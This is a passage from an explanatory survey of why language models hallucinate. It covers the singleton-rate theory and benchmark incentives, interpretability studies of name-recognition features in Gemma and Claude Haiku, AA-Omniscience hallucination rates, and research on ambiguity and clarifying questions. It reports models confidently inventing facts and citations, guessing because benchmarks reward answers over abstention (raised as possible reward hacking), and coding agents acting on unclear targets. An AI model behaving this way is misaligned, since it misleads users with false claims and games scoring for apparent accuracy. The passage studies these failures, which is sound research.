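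This depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues compare the requirement to a weather forecaster's average forecast matching how often it rains, which is a fairly undemanding standard. Pretraining tends to meet it, because if a model gave the texts above the threshold too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce its training penalty, so training should make that adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A badly calibrated model can avoid errors altogether. For example, one that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, but it is a very poor model of how people write.

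Missing facts are only one reason a model might fail to judge whether a statement is true. Another is that the model may be poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had no more contact with the world than V3 did, but it got the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out letter by letter.

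### Facts that appear once

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training text alone. They call a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, not counting examples that say "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

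A model could have memorised the birthdays it saw only once, so those need not be the ones it gets wrong. Their number indicates how many birthdays it never saw. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing and also applies to birdwatching. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, she should expect about a fifth of her next sightings to be of species new to her. When asked about unfamiliar people, a calibrated model gives a date about as often as its training examples do, and for each person 364 possible dates are wrong.

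The exact theorem has three corrections, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the minimum is over all questions. With a billion training examples, the first two corrections are about 0.005 each for birthdays, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%, less δ. With a million examples, the second correction alone is nearly 0.12, so the guaranteed minimum is much lower. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can get close to this limit, so in their simplified setting the singleton rate almost entirely determines the lowest error rate such a learner can reach.

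The theorem covers any procedure that learns from N examples, whether or not it has senses. This is a serious problem for the view that missing grounding explains errors of this kind. A robot with cameras and a lifetime of experience could not work out Adam Kalai's birthday by looking at him. If it once saw the date on his birthday cake, it would know his birthday, but that would not help it with people whose birthdays it had never seen. People can't work out birthdays by looking either, and they mostly avoid stating false ones by saying they don't know.

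The evidence for the statistical account was at first purely mathematical. Santosh Vempala called the work of Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" when he presented it in a talk. In the later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues say that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

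Paper titles are an awkward case for that version. Authors publicize their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for getting them wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but singletons can't be the main explanation for false citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse store of titles than a database. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a similar idea from other theorists, who treat language models as lossy compressors. On this view, models lose some detail when they fit their training text into a limited number of parameters, so they could garble even a title that appears often.

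### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could in principle stop a model from stating falsehoods, because a finished assistant need not match the habits of its training text and could say "I don't know" far more often than people do in print. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01 points, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4 and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

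Two OpenAI models illustrate what such scoring favours. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, which the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives as 2. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers, the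 same guess would average 0.6 points. At 80% confidence, answering would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. Some human exams already work this way, including the mathematics competitions of the Mathematical Association of America.

The proposal can also be used to test the two explanations, because it changes only the stakes. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models of the time and scored them with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the questions mentioned this penalty, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also abstained more as the stated stakes went up. GPT-5-mini abstained less when it was told to make its best guess, leaving only 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its errors rose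 from 20.8% to 76.7% and its correct answers only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so most of its earlier abstentions had evidently been sensible.

So a good part of the error rate depends on what the model's instructions reward, and missing reference can't explain that part. Much of the error rate remains even when wrong answers are penalized. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Because the experiment changed only the instructions, it shows that models adjust to stated stakes, but not that years of accuracy leaderboards made them guess.

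*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the 2025 preprint names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper proposes comparing questions that have no answer with questions about obscure but real things, because a model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

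Worden could argue that some of these results support his view, because a sentence telling the model how the examiner will score it is a piece of common ground. Students know whether they are sitting an exam or chatting with a friend, and they guess accordingly, whereas a model without such a sentence has to infer how the examiner will penalize a wrong answer. But one line of text supplied that common ground, without the separate module that Worden would build for it.

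### Is hallucination inevitable?

Floridi and colleagues conclude that engineers can manage hallucinations but never eradicate them. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from the theory of computation in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible language models and all possible inputs, then define the "true" answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 gives, the true answer to input 2 as something other than what model 2 gives, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one input. They add that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, so any model that tries to answer all such questions will be wrong about infinitely many.

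Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that answered only from a stored list and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. This reply seems right, because the numbered-list argument counts any mismatch with the "true" answer as a hallucination, even when the model abstains. The argument also defines the true answers so that they contradict each model in turn, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or court cases. And it applies to every computable system, including a robot with cameras, so it doesn't support the idea that missing reference causes hallucinations.

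Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining helps, but argue that a model saying "I don't know" has still failed at the task because its picture of the world is incomplete. Theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite in the preprint finds a related trade-off. For a broad class of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

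### Which meaning counts as correct?

The statistical account is much less useful when the difficulty is what a word means in a particular document, as in the "Trademarks" error. Kalai and colleagues judge an answer by the prompt and the response alone, and they acknowledge that this leaves out hidden context. If a user asks about phones and means land lines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong for that user, but nothing in the prompt makes it wrong. They suggest extending the theory to cover such cases.

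The closest mathematical example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is about trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. One sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another "He lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't determine whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses more of the preceding text can easily solve this, but no model can use an exhibit that nobody has supplied.

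In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, a question that falls between the two kinds of difficulty. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues mark all three as wrong and note that a reliable assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for context. Asking for context makes sense here, though it wouldn't for a question about someone's birthday, because different communities can use the same four letters for different things.

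A more basic limit is that the theorems start from a set of texts that somebody has already sorted into valid and erroneous, and they hold however that person did the sorting. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is a statement that the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 preprint allows the sorting to use real facts instead, but anyone sorting statements about the distribution agreement has to know what "Trademarks" refers to in it. Because the bound counts errors after somebody has settled what the words mean, it can't show that reference is unimportant.

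Penalties for wrong answers have a similar weakness, because they discourage a model from answering only when its confidence is low. Suppose a model wrongly takes "Trademarks" in its everyday sense and is 95% confident in its answer. Based on that confidence, its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points at t = 0.75, where a mistake loses 3 points, and 0.5 points at t = 0.9, where a mistake loses 9. It will therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

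## Can a model tell whether it knows what a name refers to?

Penalties for wrong answers can help only if something inside a model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have found such a signal for names. Some internal features respond to familiar names and others to unfamiliar ones, and changing these features can make a model decline a question or invent an answer. But a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact someone asks for, and some fabrications seem to come from this mismatch.

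### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B (2 and 9 billion parameters), and repeated much of the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading chatbots.

The researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough, since a model can get a fact right by guessing.

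Next, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They wanted a feature that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked the features by their worst result across the four categories. The top-ranked feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". They searched similarly for the opposite pattern and found a feature that responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

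Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation on ordinary web text between a feature's activity and how predictable the token was (0.07 at most). This suggests that the features do not merely register the unusual tokens that obscure names tend to contain. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Across the three models, the "unknown" feature was active for 53% to 76% of these titles and the "known" feature for 6% to 22%. The signal is therefore real but far from perfect, although some of the apparent errors may be new songs that share a title with an old one.

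The feature, which developed from text alone, tracks whether the model can recall anything about a name, not whether the name has a referent. The unknown names used to find it belonged to real players, films, cities and songs, but it also responds to "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist. The model barely distinguishes an obscure person from an imaginary one.

### Changing the signal

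To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions they couldn't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown names in each category and counted how often the model declined. Then they added one of the features to the model's internal vectors and counted again.

Boosting the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. After its parameters were altered so that it could no longer represent this feature, the model declined far less often than before. Boosting randomly chosen features served as a control.

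One question about the player Leo Barnhorst shows the effect. Gemma 2 2B had no information about him, but when asked where he was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. With a moderate boost to the "unknown" feature, it replied that it did not have access to such information. With a very large boost, its replies became garbled.

Boosting the "known" feature instead was less effective. The unmodified model declined a question about the imaginary Wilson Brown, and the boost made it invent an answer. Across all the questions, though, the boost reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. The boosts were also large, about twice as long as the vectors they were added to, so the experiments show more clearly what the features can do than how much they affect the model in normal use.

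The researchers found the features in versions of Gemma that had only been pretrained, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat versions. Pretraining seems to produce the signal, and post-training then teaches the model to act on it, which fits the statistical account.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, extract facts about a name, such as a player's team. These heads draw more heavily on known names than on unknown ones. Boosting the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B made them draw less on a name, even a famous one.

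A model's statements about its own knowledge can be less reliable than its internal state. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Boosting the features shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues that replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable stand-in trained to imitate them. Researchers can then trace how features strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer.

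The Anthropic researchers tested Haiku with a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave the same model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it produced "Pickleball". The model's parameters were identical in both cases, and so was any link they held between the name and a person, so the fabrication depended on whether the model was acting as an assistant.

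The tracing suggested how the chat format makes this difference:

1. The format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. The model's starting point is therefore to decline.
2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen this tendency.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model is then free to reply "Basketball".

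The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave odd, uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop Haiku answering the question about Jordan, whereas boosting the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B made it decline a question about a star player. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. In these studies, recognising a name affected whether a model answered, but the details may differ between models.

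### The wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy

This mechanism can go wrong when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. The Anthropic researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not co-write it. The guess was sensible, since both he and the paper are associated with deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks.

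Haiku did better with a less famous researcher. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, it said it could not confidently name one. Its "can't answer" features were active and its "known answer" features were not. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer for Batson as well.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features, and eventually the model declined to answer. The most likely explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, this recognition switched off its tendency to decline, and it then produced the most plausible title it could. The researchers propose this tentatively, based on a single case.

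The example fits poorly with the idea that fabrications come from missing reference. Chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but the title in this example belongs to a real paper, and the only error was linking it to Karpathy. Haiku also gave a better answer about Batson, even though it had learned less about him than about Karpathy.

A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes another case in which a model recognizes a name but has wrong information about it. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the recognition features affects this wrong answer much as it affects correct ones. The features affect whether the model uses its stored information about the tower, regardless of whether that information is correct.

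There is some evidence of a more specific warning signal, which would help in cases like these. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had tried to answer and searched for features whose activity differed before right and wrong answers. The best one was more active before wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this feature is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer could use such a signal to catch some errors, but it would miss many others.

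### How often models answer when they don't know

The experiments on how a model can decline to answer used only a few older models, so they can't show how often current ones decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions in law, health, software engineering, business, the humanities and the sciences. The models cannot search the web or consult documents. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

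An AI program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" with one that specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The test therefore shows what models do when they lack a fact, but little about how they handle a word with several meanings.

Another model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, while 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are:

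Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. The rate covers only short factual questions, whereas "hallucination" usually has a broader meaning.

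When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

The latest figures are much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and index (67) of any model on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partially answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/(12 + 9) = 57%, though it could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded.

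Fable 5.2 rarely gives a wrong answer, because it can answer most of the questions correctly. When it can't answer one correctly, it guesses wrong more than half the time. A user can expect about one in eight of its definite answers to these questions to be wrong.

The table below compares it with some earlier models. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, except for Fable 5.2's share, which follows from its index.

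| Model | Test date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | by September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
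| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last row comes from a different set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version. The change lowered most models' scores, so the comparison with 2025 probably understates how much the best models have improved. Some of the questions are public, so companies could train on them, but across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

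The Fable results may include some answers from other Claude models, because Anthropic's system passes them some requests that it flags on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that these models produced about 4% of the output for Fable 5.1 across its wider set of tests.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have hallucination rates of 4% on the current test, the lowest Artificial Analysis lists. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places on the index at different settings. The lowest of those three scores is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored higher. Since they give so few wrong answers, a score of at most 64 means neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. They must have declined or only partially answered roughly a third of the questions or more, compared with 9% for Fable 5.2.

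Which behaviour is better depends on how serious a mistake is. The index takes off one point for each wrong answer. If it took off three, as in an exam with a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable 5.2's score would fall to 79 − 36 = 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% that got only half the questions right would score 50 − 6 = 44. These calculations do not account for the models' tendency to abstain more when the stated stakes are higher.

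A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, with a tiny fraction of the parameters of a leading chatbot. More knowledge can also come with more guessing. Fable 5.1 got slightly more questions right than Fable 5, but it also tried to answer more of those it didn't know. Artificial Analysis found that these two effects cancelled out in the index.

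Comparing hallucination rates between models with very different accuracy requires caution, because each model's rate is measured on a different set of questions. The 21% that Fable 5.2 failed to answer correctly are presumably harder than the much larger set that Claude 4.5 Haiku failed to answer correctly, and they may be harder to recognise as unanswerable. Comparing models that know about the same amount gives better evidence.

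Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 got another 49% wrong and Grok 4 only 39%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed even more. Artificial Analysis put their accuracy at 56% and 55% in early 2026, but the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google had evidently made the newer model guess less often without giving it more knowledge.

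All these models went through broadly similar training, but models with the same knowledge confidently state falsehoods at different rates, so missing reference alone can't determine how often they do it. Companies disclose little about their training, so nobody outside Google can tell exactly why the two Gemini models differ. But the experiments on Gemma and Haiku show that training can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to decline to answer.

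Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was a point lower than its predecessor's. This is evidence against the idea that its words were better connected to the world, because a better connection to the facts should have produced more correct answers. Someone might suggest that idea if they think, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that post-training can connect a model's words to the world.

Missing reference could still help explain why models can't answer so many questions in the first place, but limited model size is a competing explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose parameters are public, even though a larger text-trained model has no more contact with the world than a smaller one.

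## What does a model do when a word has more than one possible meaning?

Familiar words can mislead a model much as familiar names do. A model may have learned several meanings of a word and still be unable to tell which one the user intends. It can then guess, cover several meanings, or ask the user to clarify.

Sometimes the wording itself shows that more than one answer is possible. This can happen in at least three ways:

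- A word has several senses. "What is a bat?" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- A phrase could pick out several things. In a conversation that has mentioned a helicopter and an owl, "Why can it fly?" could be about either.
- A request leaves out a detail. Every word in "Who was the president?" is clear, but the answer depends on the year.

In other cases, such as the "Trademarks" clause, nothing in the text signals that the word is ambiguous. A careful reader would notice that "Who was the president?" is incomplete but might have no reason to question the meaning of "Trademarks".

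### Words with several senses

Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models of the time to define 164 English nouns that each have clearly distinct meanings. They worded the request in three ways: as a plain question, as a request for simple language, and as "Explain 'word' like I am 5 years old". They called an answer complete if it gave all the meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database, or if it mentioned that there were others or asked for the context. The lowest and highest shares of complete answers were:

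| Request | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 69% (DeepSeek v3) | 84% (Qwen3-30B) |
| Simple language | 22% (GPT-4o mini) | 44% (Qwen3-30B) |
| For a five-year-old | 1% (GPT-4o mini) | 16% (Qwen3-30B) |

GPT-4o mini listed several meanings when asked plainly about "bat", but described only the animal when answering in simple language. When a model left meanings out, it tended to keep the most common ones.

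The models still had the other meanings available when they left them out. When Ellinger and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to the request that some words have more than one meaning, Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete answers for a five-year-old rose from about 3% to 54%. The reminder didn't always help, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's share on the plain question by 17 percentage points. But missing reference is a poor explanation for these omissions, because the reminder named no meanings and so can't have given Llama the other meanings of "bat".

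Some of them may not be mistakes. A parent explaining "bat" to a five-year-old would probably describe only the animal. Ellinger and colleagues reply that a simple answer could still mention that the word has other meanings. That seems right for an adult who asks for simple language because English is their second language, but less obviously right for the child.

The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, on 116 pairs of better and worse answers. On words outside this training set, it then gave complete answers to 76% of requests for simple language, but to only 19% of requests for an explanation suited to a five-year-old. They did not test it on words with a single meaning, so it may have learned to mention other meanings even when there are none.

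### "Why can it fly?"

A definition request comes with no context, but in *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave models short conversations that mentioned a few things, then asked about "it". In 52 of the conversations, only one thing fitted the question. For example, if the conversation mentioned a helicopter and a drum, "Why can it fly?" had to be about the helicopter. In another 227, two things fitted, such as a helicopter and an owl, and a third did not. Other questions asked why "it" is sweet, hot or made of wood. Ellinger and Groh translated everything from English into Arabic, Chinese, French and Russian.

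An answer counted as acceptable if it asked a clarifying question, hedged ("if you meant the helicopter...") or covered everything that fitted. When only one thing fitted, all five models gave acceptable answers more than 90% of the time, though many of these answers also mentioned the thing that didn't fit.

When a word could refer to either of two things, the models differed widely. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 81% of the English questions, while Qwen3-32B had the highest average across the five languages, at 70%. GPT-4o mini stayed below 13% in every language. The models did much worse when asked to use simple language, and the highest average fell to 38%.

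Few of the acceptable answers asked for clarification. Averaged across the languages, GPT-4o hedged 35% of the time and asked for clarification about 5%. When asked to use simple language, the five models answered directly in 97% of cases.

Ellinger and Groh attribute this habit partly to post-training. The people who judge a model's answers usually see one reply at a time, and they tend to prefer a long answer that covers everything to a clarifying question that would only help in the next turn. This resembles the statistical account of why models guess when they lack a fact, because in both cases the scoring gives little reward for withholding an answer.

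Training can reverse this behavior. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 1,388 pairs of answers to questions about flying, its share of acceptable answers to questions about other properties rose from 13% to 96%, and it asked for clarification 60% of the time. However, the 96% overstates the model's ability, because every question in the test was ambiguous and a clarifying question always counted as acceptable. A model that only asked clarifying questions would have scored 100%.

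### Do newer models ask?

In 2023, Alisa Liu and colleagues found with their AmbiEnt benchmark that the best models at the time handled ambiguous sentences poorly. Those models are long out of date, and later studies test more specifically whether models notice an ambiguity and how they respond to it.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models can recognize an ambiguous question and whether they ask for clarification when given one. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each was ambiguous. But they nearly always answered when given only the question itself.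 Even the Claude models, which asked most often, sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The "knowing" in the title may be too strong. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would identify all of the ambiguous ones. The experiment shows that the models can raise the possibility of ambiguity when asked to, but not that they reliably recognise it.

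Su and Cardie also supplied Wikipedia passages with the questions. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable without showing which answer the user wanted.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are more recent though no longer the strongest available. They simulated a user who has one reading of a question in mind and reveals it only if the model asks about it or gets it wrong. Both models usually answered straight away. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. On general knowledge questions, the averages per conversation were:

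| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Conversations without any of these faults | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 32% | 63% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 25% | 60% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39% | 65% |

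Telling the model to ask clarifying questions cut its wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but it then asked so many needless questions that fewer conversations went smoothly. Sometimes it had correctly inferred what the user meant and asked for confirmation anyway. The detailed guidance, which the researchers wrote after reviewing 600 conversations, worked better than either extreme. Final accuracy hardly changed, because the simulated user corrected wrong assumptions and the model could try again, but a real user who doesn't notice a wrong assumption won't correct it.

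GPT-5.4's 32% without instructions is about what a model could score by always guessing. Dutta and colleagues split 1,142 questions into 3,649 readings and gave each reading equal weight. A model that never asked and always gave the same answer to the same question could therefore match the user's reading in at most 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations, or 31%. Real users presumably mean the most common reading more often than that, so guessing would work better for them than it did in this test. It would mainly fail those who mean something less common, since the models tended to assume the United States over Britain and a film over a radio programme.

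A wrong guess matters more when the model can act on it, as an agent does when it carries out tasks with software tools. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on instructions for running computer systems. When an agent acted on the wrong target, it was usually because the instruction had left the target unclear.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends heavily on the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four "harnesses", the programs that assemble a model's input and manage its tools. They made parts of 48 tasks ambiguous or left them out. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. All four harnesses used the same models, so what the models' words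 refer to cannot explain the difference.

Omitting information did more harm than making it ambiguous. With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. They succeeded in 25.0% when the goal had several reasonable readings, such as a request for a suitable summary of a file where the original asked for a line count, and in 12.5% when no goal was stated. The two lower rates somewhat understate what the agents could do, because nobody answered their questions and a run that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised these rates to about 32% and 37%, respectively. The agents with no goal would have gained more mainly because they asked more often.

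Developers can also train an agent to judge when to ask for clarification. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure is more informative because it also counts needless questions as errors.

### Keeping only what holds on every reading

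If a model can't ask, it could restrict itself to statements that are true whichever meaning the user intended. Floridi and colleagues derive this rule from their account of hallucination. People with different questions in mind can type the same prompt, and the safe answer contains only claims that reliable texts support for all of them. For a prompt with two readings,

safe answer ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the sets of supported claims for each reading.

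Dutta and colleagues mention a question that can illustrate the rule: "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" It could be about Cristiano Ronaldo of Portugal or Ronaldo Nazário of Brazil. Both men played for Real Madrid, so "He scored for Real Madrid" belongs to both sets of answers and is safe. Their career totals differ, so neither total is safe, and the rule excludes the number the user asked for.

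The every-reading rule is stricter than Floridi and colleagues' ordinary test for hallucination. If a user means Cristiano Ronaldo and the model gives his total, the answer passes the ordinary test because reliable texts support it for that user. It fails the every-reading rule because another user could have typed the same words and meant the Brazilian Ronaldo, so the model was right by luck.

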